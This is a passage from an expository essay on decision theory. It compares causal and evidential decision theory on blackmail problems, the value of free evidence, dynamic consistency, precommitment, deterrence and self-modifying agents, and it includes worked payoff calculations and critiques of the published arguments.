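CDT weights outcomes by the ordinary probability of each causal situation, which is a way things might be that the agent's act cannot influence. Learning something can change these probabilities, but averaged over what she might learn, they stay the same. Arntzenius proves that CDT therefore satisfies his principle, provided that she describes the situations in enough detail that each one, together with an act, determines the outcome or at least its chances.

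This proof assumes that the same facts lie outside the agent's influence at both times, as they do in XOR blackmail, so it does not establish that CDT is always dynamically consistent. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can no longer influence the contents of the box once the predictor has acted, so the proof does not apply to CDT's change of recommendation there.

### Betting against the odds

Arntzenius also describes a case in which EDT repeatedly loses money. In Schwarz's account of the case, the Yankees win 90 per cent of their games against the Red Sox, and the agent must bet on one of the teams.

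| | Yankees win (90%) | Red Sox win (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

Betting on the Yankees gains 70 cents on average, and betting on the Red Sox loses 70 cents. Suppose that just before each bet, a reliable predictor tells the evidential agent whether she will win it. If she hears that she will win, she expects to gain $2 by betting on the Red Sox or $1 by betting on the Yankees. If she hears that she will lose, she expects to lose $1 on the Red Sox or $2 on the Yankees. EDT recommends the Red Sox in both cases, so she loses nine bets out of ten. Before the predictor speaks, she would pay up to $1.40 per bet not to hear the forecast.

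A causal agent who has no idea how she will bet learns nothing about the game from the forecast, so she bets on the Yankees and makes money. But if she is more than about 82 per cent sure that she will back the Yankees, hearing that she will lose makes a Red Sox win likely enough for CDT to recommend switching. If she then becomes confident that she will switch, the same forecast makes a Yankees win likely, and CDT recommends switching back. She therefore keeps to her plan in this case only if she is unsure enough about how she will bet.

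Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, object that the example is subtly incoherent. It is certainly delicate, because the predictor cannot always give an agent a true forecast. Suppose an agent would bet on the Yankees if told she will win her bet and on the Red Sox if told she will lose it. If the Red Sox are going to win the game, she will make either forecast false. An evidentialist can also object to the comparison of average winnings, because people who bet on the Red Sox lose less than Yankees bettors among those told they will lose, and win more among those told they will win.

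Isaacs and Levinstein find it odd that the predictor forecasts whether a bet will succeed, and that the argument depends on what tends to happen in the long run. They also reject a later case by Ian Wells, in which EDT is certain to leave its followers poorer, on the grounds that the agents he compares have different beliefs. The worry about incoherence applies less to XOR blackmail, since the predictor can follow her rule truthfully whatever the agent's policy.

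### Is taking one box the mistake?

Isaacs and Levinstein think the fault behind these results is that EDT recommends acts for the sake of the evidence they provide, not that it recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. FDT and Christopher Meacham's Cohesive Decision Theory also recommend one box, but not because taking it would be good news. Cohesive Decision Theory tells an agent to do what she would have wanted, at the beginning of her life, to bind herself to do.

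Their Torture case separates these two things. When John sees a red light, he can pay $1 to make any later light red too. They add a second coin toss, which makes one of the lights bright and the other dim, to avoid a dispute about how John should reason when two moments feel identical. Given the light John sees, the chance of torture is then 90 per cent if he doesn't pay and about 86.7 per cent if he does.

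Before the first light, however, the chance of torture is 50 per cent under either policy. A policy of paying on red would cost John an average of $1.09 over the two rounds, so EDT would have him bind himself against it, yet he would pay anyway once he saw red. This happens for the same reason as in XOR blackmail, because his policy affects how often he sees the signal but not how likely the signalled event is. Isaacs and Levinstein point out that payers see more red lights than non-payers but are tortured exactly as often.

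They compare this to a company that warns people of a migraine the day before it strikes and, for an extra fee, also sends false warnings at random. The false warnings make each warning less alarming, but the customer has just as many migraines. EDT would not recommend buying them in advance. But a customer who has just received a warning would be pleased to learn that she had bought them. John can't tell which round he is in, so paying now gives him evidence that he may have paid before.

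Arif Ahmed would reserve the word "ostrich" for a theory that recommended changing one's beliefs directly, for instance by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine, and EDT does not recommend that. Isaacs and Levinstein agree about the pill and don't insist on the word, but they still think John's payment is a mistake.

They are more forgiving of a case they call Optional Newcomb. The experimenters will show the agent what is in the opaque box unless she pays them $1. She knows that if she sees inside she will take both boxes, and that the predictor will have foreseen this and left the box empty. Under EDT, she should therefore pay. Her dollar buys her protection from a later choice that she now thinks is bad. An evidential agent who pays to have her mail stopped in XOR blackmail gets the same protection, but if she pays the predictor, she gets only better news, as John does.

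### Turning down free evidence

Paying to stay ignorant conflicts with a theorem that goes back to Leonard Savage's work in the 1950s. It concerns an agent who can observe something at no cost before she acts. Let *b* be an act, *K* a state of the world and *E* what she might observe:

$$\sum_E P(E)\,\max_b\sum_K P(K\mid E)\,u(b,K)\;\ge\;\max_b\sum_K P(K)\,u(b,K)$$

The left side is what she expects if she looks first, and the right side is what she expects if she acts at once. The left side can't be smaller, because she could look, ignore what she sees, and do whatever seemed best before. Averaged over the possible observations, the value of doing this equals the right side. Choosing the best act after each observation can't do worse and may do better. Yudkowsky and Soares note that even evidence she expects to be misleading does no harm, because she can disregard it. They find it alarming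 that an evidential agent can expect to suffer from learning more.

The theorem assumes that the states are probabilistically independent of her acts, including the act of looking. Everitt and colleagues drop this assumption in a Newcomb problem where the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. An evidential agent who looks takes both boxes whatever she sees, so her looking is evidence that the box is empty. If the predictor is right about her choice 99 per cent of the time, then according to EDT looking is worth $11,000 and not looking is worth $990,000, so she would pay up to $979,000 not to look. A causal agent takes both boxes either way and doesn't care whether she looks.

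CDT can turn down free evidence too, but only when looking is symptomatic, meaning that the act of looking is evidence about something it does not cause (Dziurosz-Serafinowicz 2023, *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism*).

His example simplifies one by Patrick Maher. A black box and a white box each hold a coin. The agent may bet that the black box's coin is heads up. The bet is worth 1 to her if she is right and −2 if she is wrong, and not betting is worth 0. She may look in the white box first. A professor, Finkelstein, has predicted whether she will look, and if he thought she would, he left the black box's coin heads up. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz assumes that Finkelstein is right 90 per cent of the time and calculates that, under CDT, looking is worth −0.777 and not looking is worth 0.

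His figures are inconsistent. The agent ends up either 80 or 40 per cent confident of heads, with equal probability, so her average confidence is 60 per cent when it should be 90. But the result holds with consistent numbers. Suppose that Finkelstein leaves the coin tails up if he thinks she won't look, she starts 50 per cent confident of heads, and the coin in the white box matches the other one 60 per cent of the time.

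If she looks, the fact that she looked makes heads 90 per cent likely. What she sees changes this to 93 or 86 per cent, and CDT recommends betting in either case. At the outset, though, CDT uses a 50 per cent probability of heads whether she looks or not. At that probability, looking leads to a bet with an expected value of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5. If she doesn't look, she will think heads only 10 per cent likely and won't bet, which has a value of 0. So CDT recommends not looking.

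CDT is also dynamically inconsistent here. At the outset, the plan "look, but don't bet" is worth 0 and is as good as any other, yet CDT recommends betting once she has looked. This is because she then counts her having looked as evidence about the coin, which CDT doesn't allow her to do when she evaluates the plan at the outset.

Dziurosz-Serafinowicz proposes to repair CDT by forbidding any act that is not ratifiable, and argues that looking at free evidence is always ratifiable. If the agent supposes that she will look, she already gives heads the 90 per cent probability that her later self will start from. Looking is then worth 0.7 and not looking is worth 0. He acknowledges that in some problems no act is ratifiable, so the rule forbids everything the agent could do.

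### Plans that evidential decision theory does keep

Gerard Rothfus proved in 2020 that an evidential agent never reverses her ranking of plans merely because she has carried out a step of one. The plan specified that step, so she had already counted its value as news when she ranked the plans. She can reverse her ranking only after learning about something other than her own actions, such as the arrival of a letter.

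Whether she does so depends on how she evaluates a conditional plan such as "if the letter comes, I pay". *Bradley Conditionals and Dynamic Choice* (Huttegger and Rothfus, 2021) compares two readings of such a plan. On the first, which logicians often use, a conditional is true whenever its first part is false or its second part is true. The plan then holds if no letter comes or if she pays, so learning that it holds is partly evidence about whether a letter comes. Rothfus showed that EDT can be dynamically inconsistent on this reading.

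On the other reading, which they take from the philosopher Richard Bradley, the agent supposes that the letter has in fact come and asks how good the news would be that she pays. They impose two conditions:

- The plan "if *E*, do *a*" ranks at least as high as "if *E*, do *b*" exactly when "*E* and *a*" is at least as good news as "*E* and *b*".
- The value of a plan that covers several possible observations is the sum of the values of its parts.

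Huttegger and Rothfus prove that an evidential agent who evaluates plans in this way is dynamically consistent in every decision problem they consider. If a plan is best at the start, each part of it is still best when she reaches it. If some part were not, replacing it with a better one would have given her a better plan at the start.

Their theorem applies to XOR blackmail. On this reading, the plan to pay ranks best before any letter comes, because getting the letter and paying is better news than getting it and refusing. An evidentialist who pays is therefore consistent, but she still expects to lose $990 more than a refuser. The reading evaluates each response assuming that the letter has arrived, so it leaves out how the response affects the letter's chances of arriving.

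Huttegger and Rothfus argue that people ordinarily plan this way. In their example, an applicant with low self-esteem is sure that a prestigious law firm won't hire her. If it did make her an offer, she would conclude that the job was worse than she had thought, so she plans to turn it down. She is planning for the situation she would actually be in, since planning for an offer from the firm as she now imagines it would be useless to her. This is sensible for job offers, but less clearly so when someone decides whether to make the offer by predicting how she would respond.

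Everitt and colleagues achieve consistency differently, with agents that work backwards from the last choice and consider only policies they will go on to follow. An EDT agent can do this in two ways, treating either just her next act or her whole future policy as evidence. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a parasite that makes people fond of cats. An agent may visit a doctor, who can test for the parasite and remove it for a fee, and may later meet a kitten.

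Both kinds of evidential agent would decline to pet the kitten, because petting it is a sign of infection. An agent who treats her whole policy as evidence therefore concludes, before she has met any kitten, that she is probably healthy, and she skips the doctor. An agent who treats only her next act as evidence goes to the doctor. CDT never treats the agent's own acts as evidence, so it has only one version, which recommends seeing the doctor and petting the kitten. In XOR blackmail, both versions of EDT recommend paying once the letter has arrived, because paying or refusing is the only act left and so the next act is the whole policy.

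### Does it help to see the change coming?

An evidentialist can reply that a sophisticated agent does not abandon her plan, because she knows before the letter comes that she would pay, and so never plans to refuse. She chooses the best of her present options, given what she will do later, and buys the contract if it costs less than $990.

Arntzenius accepts that foresight can protect an agent from some losses. He imagines someone who would pay 10 cents today to change Thursday's orange juice to coffee, and who knows she would pay 10 cents tomorrow to change it back. A merchant could take 20 cents from her and leave her with the juice. She can decline the first trade if she foresees the second, but Arntzenius still finds it worrying that her preferences will switch for no good reason.

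Foresight protects the evidential agent less well in XOR blackmail. The juice drinker can keep her money by doing nothing, but the evidential agent needs someone to sell her a contract or stop her mail. If nobody does, she knows she will probably get a letter and pay $1,000, and that she would be better off if she were someone who refused to pay.

She might also ask why her earlier opinion should count for more than her later one, which rests on more evidence. Huttegger and Rothfus likewise see no essential reason to privilege an agent's initial attitudes when judging whether she is rational. But the objection to EDT does not depend on privileging them, because she would pay before the letter to stop herself from following EDT's later advice, and pay after it to get out of the contract she had bought on EDT's advice.

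## What does causal decision theory do when the threat is real?

Causal decision theory recommends against paying in the termite case because the $1,000 would not prevent any harm. Other blackmailers have set a harm in motion that payment would stop, and then both CDT and EDT recommend paying.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a case of this kind, Counterfactual Blackmail, in the same paper as their stock market version of XOR blackmail. An artificial agent has again grown rich by trading, and a researcher has its source code and can predict it perfectly. This time she has also written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost her and the agent at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus lies dormant for a day and then activates unless the agent has wired her $100 million. She is very risk-averse, so she will release it only if she is quite sure the agent will pay. If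 she releases it, she sends the agent proof along with her demand.

Mechanical blackmail, the later version by Yudkowsky and Soares, has smaller sums and a human target. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and the agent. She has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them, unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She cannot stop the program once it is running. She predicts the agent perfectly and runs the program if and only if she foresees that the agent would pay on receiving the demand.

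### Once the program is running

Suppose the demand has arrived. The program is running whatever the agent does next, and wiring the money will stop it. CDT therefore gives these values:

$$U_{\mathrm{CDT}}(\text{pay})=-1{,}000\qquad U_{\mathrm{CDT}}(\text{refuse})=-1{,}000{,}000$$

EDT gives the same values, because the agent knows from the demand that the program is running, so her choice is no longer evidence about that. Under both theories, the trading agent should also pay, since losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million.

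An infallible blackmailer sends demands only to people who will pay, so an agent who receives one can be certain of paying. EDT then cannot evaluate refusing, so it can only recommend paying. If the blackmailer has any chance of error, CDT and EDT can both compare the two acts, and both recommend paying once the demand has arrived, however large that chance is. In XOR blackmail, by contrast, EDT recommends paying only if the predictor is accurate enough.

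### The plan that both theories preferred

Now suppose the agent learns about the blackmailer before the blackmailer makes any forecast. If she could reliably commit to refusing, the blackmailer would foresee this and leave her alone. A policy of paying would cost her $1,000.

| | Refuse | Pay | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, before the forecast | $0 | −$1,000 | Refuse |
| CDT, after the demand | −$1,000,000 | −$1,000 | Pay |
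| EDT, before the forecast | $0 | −$1,000 | Refuse |
| EDT, after the demand | −$1,000,000 | −$1,000 | Pay |

CDT is therefore dynamically inconsistent here, just as EDT is, even though the agent's desires have not changed and her policy provided for the demand. Under either theory she would spend up to $1,000 beforehand to bind herself to refuse, and the trading agent would spend up to $100 million. Unless she can bind herself, she will pay when the demand arrives. The blackmailer can work this out as easily as she can, and targets her because of it.

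CDT stops ranking refusal higher once the blackmailer has made her forecast, because no policy can influence the forecast after that. EDT continues to rank refusal higher until the agent learns that the program is running.

As in Newcomb's problem, the agent can no longer influence the forecast once the predictor has made it, so Arntzenius's proof about foreseeable regret doesn't protect CDT here.

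This case differs from XOR blackmail in two ways. The agent's policy affects whether anyone threatens her with harm, so a policy of refusing is worth much more beforehand than the fee it saves. Paying also prevents the harm, so it is worth doing once the threat has been made. CDT counts each of these effects only while it is still in the future. In Soares and Fallenstein's example, a programmer who follows CDT and is about to write a trading agent's code will write an agent that refuses. If she had to act in the agent's place after the virus was out, she would pay.

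A defender of CDT might say that the plan to refuse never fails, because an agent who really had that plan would never receive a demand from an infallible blackmailer. Whether this is a good reply depends on what a plan has to cover. Van Hees and Roy (2007), in *Intentions, Decisions and Rationality*, distinguish a strategy, which specifies a choice at every decision point, from a plan of action, which omits the points that the plan itself rules out. They remark that for an ideal agent facing chance alone, what she would do after departing from her own plan usually has no consequences. With a predictor, it can have very large consequences, because the blackmailer decides whether to make a demand by predicting how the agent would respond to one, and a plan that omits her response gives the blackmailer nothing to predict.

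The reply also fails for an agent who follows CDT. Although she ranked refusing best, she has received a demand, and under CDT she should now pay. If the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes, even a committed refuser will occasionally receive a demand.

### How often can the blackmailer be wrong?

Suppose that the blackmailer always targets payers and wrongly targets refusers with probability *e*. A payer loses $1,000 for certain, and a refuser loses $1,000,000 with probability *e*. Refusing is the better policy when

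$$1{,}000{,}000\,e<1{,}000,$$

that is, when *e* is below 0.1 per cent.

| Chance that she targets a refuser | Expected cost of refusing | Expected cost of paying | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $1,000 | Refuse |
| 0.011% | $110 | $1,000 | Refuse |
| 0.09% | $900 | $1,000 | Refuse |
| 0.11% | $1,100 | $1,000 | Pay |
| 1% | $10,000 | $1,000 | Pay |

Yudkowsky and Soares correctly calculate that refusing costs $900 on average when the chance of error is 0.09 per cent. FDT recommends refusing at that rate, but they write that an agent who follows it would pay if the chance were 0.011 per cent. That does not fit their payoffs, since refusing would then cost only $110 on average. They may have meant 0.11 per cent, where it costs $1,100.

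The blackmailer may also overlook some payers. If she targets payers with probability *d*, demands *D* and threatens a loss of *L*, refusing is the better policy when

$$e\,L<d\,D,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{e}{d}<\frac{D}{L}.$$

Whether refusing is the better policy therefore depends on how often she targets refusers compared with payers. In mechanical blackmail, the demand is a thousandth of the damage, so refusing is better only if she targets refusers less than a thousandth as often as payers. In Counterfactual Blackmail, the demand is two-thirds of the damage, so refusing is better even if the researcher targets refusers 60 per cent as often as payers. CDT is dynamically inconsistent whenever the relative rate of targeting refusers is below the ratio of demand to damage. Above that ratio, paying is the better policy both before and after the demand, so the inconsistency disappears.

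A modest demand therefore helps the blackmailer for a reason unrelated to CDT. If she targets every payer and wrongly targets 1 per cent of refusers, she can demand anything up to $10,000 and paying will be the better policy, even for someone who commits to a policy in advance.

But the blackmailer has to consider her own losses, because publication costs her $1,000,000 as well. If she wants to come out ahead on average, she should start the program only when the chance of payment is above

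$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000+1{,}000}\approx 99.9\%.$$

The researcher with the virus would need to be only 60 per cent sure to come out ahead on average, but she dislikes risk, so she will want to be surer than that.

How sure the blackmailer can be of her forecasts depends partly on how many people pay. If half of her possible targets are payers, she gains on average by acting on her forecasts only if *e*/*d* is below 0.1 per cent, and at that accuracy her targets also do better to refuse. If 90 per cent are payers, she gains if *e*/*d* is below 0.9 per cent. At an error rate of 0.5 per cent, for instance, she profits, while a refuser expects to lose $5,000 and a payer loses $1,000. Each target then does better to pay because so many others pay, although all would be safe if everyone refused.

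### The blackmail as a game

Game theorists would draw mechanical blackmail as a tree. The blackmailer moves first and chooses whether to start the program. If she starts it, the target chooses whether to pay.

| How the game ends | Blackmailer | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Program not started | $0 | $0 |
| Started, target pays | +$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| Started, target refuses | −$1,000,000 | −$1,000,000 |

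They would solve it by backward induction, which starts from the last choice and works back to the first. At the last choice, the target prefers losing $1,000 to losing $1,000,000, so she pays. The blackmailer foresees this and starts the program.

This tree has another equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by changing her strategy alone. The target plans to refuse if the program starts, and the blackmailer doesn't start it. The blackmailer would lose $1,000,000 by starting it, and the target already has her best possible result. But Reinhard Selten's standard of subgame perfection excludes this equilibrium, because the target would not go through with her refusal if the program did start. A subgame is the part of a game that remains from some point of choice onwards, and Selten requires the players' strategies to be in equilibrium in every subgame, even those the players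 never reach. The only equilibrium that meets this standard is the one where the blackmailer starts the program and the target pays, and CDT also recommends paying.

A threat is credible, in this sense, if the person who makes it would want to carry it out when the time came. Without her program, the blackmailer's threat would not be credible. If she had to publish the information herself after the target refused, it would cost her $1,000,000 and gain her nothing, so she would not do it. A target who follows CDT would foresee this and refuse, so the blackmailer would have no reason to make the demand. The program takes this choice away from her by making the threat automatic. A target who follows CDT is therefore protected against empty threats but exposed to automatic ones.

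A blackmailer who knows only that her target follows CDT can work out that the target will pay, without any special ability to predict. Prediction matters because it might let the target act first. In a comment on problems with predictors, Nicolas Macé proposes treating a perfect predictor as a second player who observes the agent's choice and makes the best response to it. Economists call the agent in such a game a Stackelberg leader and the predictor a Stackelberg follower, after a model in which one firm fixes its output before its rival does.

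In this version, the target chooses a policy and the blackmailer then reacts to it. She starts the program only if the policy is to pay. By backward induction, the target should now refuse. The payoffs are the same as before, so the target gains $1,000 by moving first, and the blackmailer loses the same amount.

Some people conclude that the dispute is about how to describe the problem. *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), from MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares worked, includes a correspondent's opinion that game theorists would get such cases right once someone had specified them fully. The correspondent thinks the difficulty lies in formalising problems that contain very good predictors, not in people's decision theories. Elias Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* proposes a similar division of labour. It suggests using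 the name "commitment theory" for the ideas behind FDT that people developed on the online forum LessWrong, so that they no longer look like a rival to CDT.

Even once the game is specified, the result depends on whether the target can go back on her policy. If she can't, she has no choice left when the demand comes, so CDT cannot recommend refusing when she adopts the policy and paying later. If she can choose again, the game has three moves. She adopts a policy, the blackmailer reacts, and she then pays or refuses. Backward induction starts from the last move, where paying is better for her, and a blackmailer who knows this will ignore her policy. She has the leader's advantage only if her policy controls what she later does, and someone who follows CDT cannot give it that control merely by deciding to refuse.

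### Attackers who lose little

Ransomware is an everyday threat with a similar structure. An attacker breaks into a company's computers, encrypts its files and offers to restore them for a fee. She would rather not attack a company that won't pay, because she would do the work and risk attracting the police without being paid. She therefore tries to judge beforehand whether the company will pay.

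Suppose the ransom is $100,000 and the files are worth $1,000,000. The company should adopt a policy of refusing if attackers attack refusers less than a tenth as often as payers. If they attack 50 per cent of payers and 4 per cent of refusers, a policy of paying costs $50,000 on average and a policy of refusing costs $40,000. But if a refusal costs an attacker $20,000 in wasted effort and risk, she gains on average whenever the chance of payment is above about 17 per cent. When a third of companies pay and she can't tell which ones they are, she will attack them all. A policy of refusing then doesn't prevent an attack, and a company that refuses expects to lose ten times as much as one that pays.

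In the philosophers' version, the blackmailer loses as much from publication as her target does, so she chooses her targets unusually carefully. Most real attackers are probably less careful, so a policy of refusing would deter them less.

Companies also have a reason to refuse that CDT can recognise, because a refusal may cause other attackers who hear of it to stay away. In Counterfactual Blackmail, refusing costs the trading agent an extra $50 million, and each later demand it prevents would have cost $100 million, so CDT would recommend refusing if that reliably prevented even one. In mechanical blackmail, refusing costs an extra $999,000 and would have to prevent 999 later demands to break even.

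Selten's chain store paradox (1978) raises a difficulty for this kind of reputation. Suppose everyone knows there will be exactly 20 blackmailers. The target will pay the last one, since she has no reputation left to protect. Refusing the nineteenth therefore cannot deter the twentieth, so she will pay the nineteenth too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier blackmailer. Selten accepted the logic but thought a sensible person would still try to build a reputation. Later game theorists showed that a small doubt about the target's character can be enough to make this worthwhile.

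### Threatening to retaliate

The agent may also be the one who makes the threat. Gregory Kavka discussed this in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), with nuclear deterrence as his main example. A country may be able to prevent a terrible attack only by intending to retaliate, although retaliation would kill many innocent people and would no longer prevent anything.

In an invented example, the country loses 100 units if it is attacked and 10 more if it retaliates. The enemy attacks with a probability of 1 per cent if it foresees retaliation and 50 per cent if it doesn't. On average, the country loses 0.01 × 110 = 1.1 units if its policy is to retaliate and 0.5 × 100 = 50 units if its policy is not to. But once the enemy has attacked, the country would lose another 10 units by retaliating and gain nothing. Both CDT and EDT therefore recommend planning to retaliate, but doing nothing after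 an attack. The plan won't deter an enemy that foresees this.

Kavka's concern was moral as well as practical. He argued that it can be right to intend an act that it would be wrong to do, because the intention may have good effects, which he called autonomous effects, even if nobody carries it out. But a rational and morally good person may be unable to form the intention, since she knows she would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate when the time came. Kavka concluded that she might then have good reason to corrupt herself by becoming the kind of person who would retaliate.

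The toxin puzzle keeps this structure but leaves out the moral stakes. Van Hees and Roy argue that standard decision theory cannot represent the million-dollar payoff, because it assigns payoffs to completed sequences of acts, whereas the billionaire pays for an intention. They attribute the puzzle to a conflict between the demand that a person's acts fit her intentions and the demand that she choose whatever has the highest payoff.

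David Gauthier argued in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984) that if forming a deterrent intention maximises expected utility, acting on it is rational even after deterrence has failed. The country's average loss of 1.1 units already includes the 1 per cent chance of having to retaliate. Gauthier thought that if the country accepted that risk because the whole policy was worth having, the failure of deterrence gives it no new reason to abandon the policy. By the same argument, a refuser whom the blackmailer has targeted by mistake should still refuse and lose the $1,000,000.

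Derek Parfit argued that an act can be irrational even when the disposition behind it is useful. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he imagines a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him irrational for a short time, so that threats no longer move him. Taking the drug is rational, because the robber can then gain nothing by threatening him, but what the man does after taking it is still irrational. A defender of CDT can say the same about refusing to pay. It is useful to be someone who refuses, but refusing is still a mistake once the program is running. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the causal decision theorists Simon Burgess and James Joyce accept that it can be rational to be inconsistent over time in this way.

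Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, makes the objection vivid with a small demand. Someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and he thinks that she obviously should. The blackmailer has already threatened her, so it no longer matters that blackmailers tend to leave refusers alone. The example is forceful partly because the demand is so small. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000 and the blackmailer threatens everyone who would pay, refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. With a less accurate blackmailer, someone who judged only by policies would pay the dollar too.

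Gauthier's argument also applies to the blackmailer. Suppose she has no program, but has resolved to publish whenever a target refuses because she expects this resolution to make targets pay. If she meets someone who has resolved never to pay, Gauthier's principle implies that both should carry out their plans, and each loses $1,000,000. Each resolution was worth adopting only because the person making it expected the other to adjust to it. Mechanical blackmail avoids this outcome by stipulating that the blackmailer adjusts to what she predicts the target will do. If she ran the program against everyone, whether or not they would pay, paying would be the better policy.

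### A promise in place of a threat

Parfit's hitchhiker problem has the same structure as mechanical blackmail, with a promise in place of the threat. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take her to the city if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce payment but can detect lies with 99 per cent accuracy. Dying would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Once she is in the city, both CDT and EDT recommend keeping the money. If she knows in the desert that she would keep it, she cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave her there. A policy of paying has an expected cost of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, and a policy of not paying has an expected cost of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this is the same problem as the one with two transparent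 boxes, although many people would pay the driver but take both boxes.

Gauthier came to think that promises and threats differ. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he no longer held that an act is rational just because it belongs to a plan that was worth adopting. When the time comes to act, the agent must also expect to do better by carrying out the plan than if she had never adopted it. The hitchhiker passes this test because she is alive and $1,000 poorer, and without her plan to pay she would probably have died in the desert. The attacked country fails it because it loses 110 units if it retaliates, and without the plan it would have lost at most 100.

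Soares and Fallenstein cite this essay as an early argument for choosing whole policies, but the essay's test does not support refusing in every case where refusal is the better policy. If the blackmailer targets a refuser by mistake, she will lose $1,000,000 by keeping to her plan. If she had never adopted it, she would have paid and lost $1,000. By Gauthier's later standard she should pay, even when the chance of such a mistake was low enough to make refusing the better policy.

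## Can causal decision theory protect itself by committing in advance?

An agent who follows CDT and knows that she would pay a blackmailer has a reason to make herself unable to pay, but whether she acts on it depends on when she gets the chance. In Newcomb's problem, CDT recommends committing to take one box, but only before the predictor has gathered the information it uses for its forecast. Soares and Fallenstein credit the philosopher Simon Burgess with explaining in 2004 why an agent who follows CDT would pay for the chance to commit.

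Under CDT, the deadline for committing may fall before the boxes are filled. If the predictor scans the agent's brain on Monday and fills the boxes on Friday, a commitment made on Tuesday is too late to affect the scan.

### What a commitment is worth

Everitt and colleagues calculate the value of signing the $300,000 contract that fines the agent $2,000 for taking both boxes. If she signs before the prediction, she nets $700,000 by taking one box and $699,000 by taking both, so she takes one. They assume that if she doesn't sign, she thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty, so under CDT, not signing and taking both boxes is worth $501,000.

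That assumption makes the contract look less valuable than it is. An agent who knows that she would take both boxes without the contract should expect the predictor to foresee this. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, she can expect only $11,000 if she doesn't sign, so she should be willing to pay up to $989,000 for the contract. Once the predictor has filled the boxes, she would refuse the contract even if it were free, since the fine would only make her leave the $1,000 behind.

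Yudkowsky and Soares observe that a causal agent would gladly commit to one-box in Newcomb's problem but would refuse to commit not to smoke in the smoking case. They conclude that the two problems must differ in a way that matters to choice, although CDT treats them alike at the time of action. But a causal decision theorist can explain the difference, because a commitment made early enough affects the prediction, while a commitment not to smoke does not affect the agent's chance of cancer.

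A contract with a fine makes taking one box the better option but still leaves the agent a choice, whereas other commitments remove the choice. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, considers an agent who turns her future self into an automaton that is sure to take one box. He thinks it uncontroversial that she should do this if she can and if she knows about the game before the prediction, but she will then decide nothing when the boxes are in front of her. On his view, a rational agent might end up taking one box, but she could not rationally decide to take it. Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, similarly concludes from Newcomb's problem and the toxin puzzle that someone can have a reason to intend an act without having a reason to do it.

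### Three moments in mechanical blackmail

In mechanical blackmail, once the program is running, the agent loses $1,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she refuses. Suppose a lawyer offers her a free device that blocks any payment to the blackmailer. The blackmailer forecasts correctly 9,999 times in 10,000, and the forecast takes into account whether the agent will accept the device.

If the agent is offered the device before the forecast, accepting it leaves a 0.01 per cent chance that the blackmailer targets her by mistake, at an expected cost of $100. If she declines, she will almost certainly receive a demand and pay it, at an expected cost of just under $1,000. CDT and EDT both recommend accepting, and paying up to about $900 for the device.

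Now suppose the offer comes after the forecast, when the agent does not yet know whether the program is running. CDT gives this a fixed probability *p*:

$$U_{\mathrm{CDT}}(\text{accept})=-1{,}000{,}000\,p\qquad U_{\mathrm{CDT}}(\text{decline})=-1{,}000\,p$$

Declining is better whenever *p* is above zero. She expects to decline and expects the blackmailer to have foreseen this, so her *p* will be 0.9999. She would therefore pay almost $999,000 to avoid the device she would have bought a moment before the forecast. EDT still recommends accepting, because accepting would be strong evidence that the blackmailer has left her alone.

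After the demand arrives, she knows that the program is running, and both theories recommend declining.

| When the offer comes | CDT: accept | CDT: decline | EDT: accept | EDT: decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the forecast | −$100 | −$1,000 | −$100 | −$1,000 |
| After the forecast, before any news | −$999,900 | −$1,000 | −$100 | −$1,000 |
| After the demand | −$1,000,000 | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 | −$1,000 |

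A causal agent has a reason to bind herself only until the forecast is made, while an evidential agent has one until she learns the result. Between those two points, the agent faces a kind of Newcomb problem, and the theories disagree about it for their usual reasons. The evidential agent keeps her reason only if the blackmailer foresaw the binding. If the lawyer turned up unexpectedly and the blackmailer made the forecast without considering him, accepting the device would be no evidence about the program, and EDT would also recommend declining.

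The difference in timing matters most when the prediction is made very early. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, imagines a Newcomb predictor who makes the forecast before the agent is born. A causal agent can never influence this forecast, so she takes both boxes and probably gets $1,000, however good she is at binding herself. An evidential agent takes one box. If both boxes are transparent, she can still bind herself to leave the $1,000 at any time before she looks. She would lose this chance only if she were born knowing what the boxes held.

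### An agent that rewrites itself

An artificial agent might not need a lawyer or a contract to commit itself, because it could change its own decision rule. But Soares and Fallenstein argue that an agent built to follow CDT would repair only some of the flaws in its rule.

Their example is a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and its exact copy. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The agent can rewrite itself once before it is copied. Afterward, the agent and its copy can each rewrite themselves once more, and then they play.

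Before the copying, CDT recommends that the agent rewrite itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change and the agent will get 2 instead of 1. After the copying, CDT recommends that the agent leave its program alone, even though its preferences haven't changed. Changing its own program can no longer change the copy's, and if the copy will cooperate with probability *p*, the agent expects 2*p* from cooperating and 2*p* + 1 from defecting. The copy reasons the same way, so both defect and get 1.

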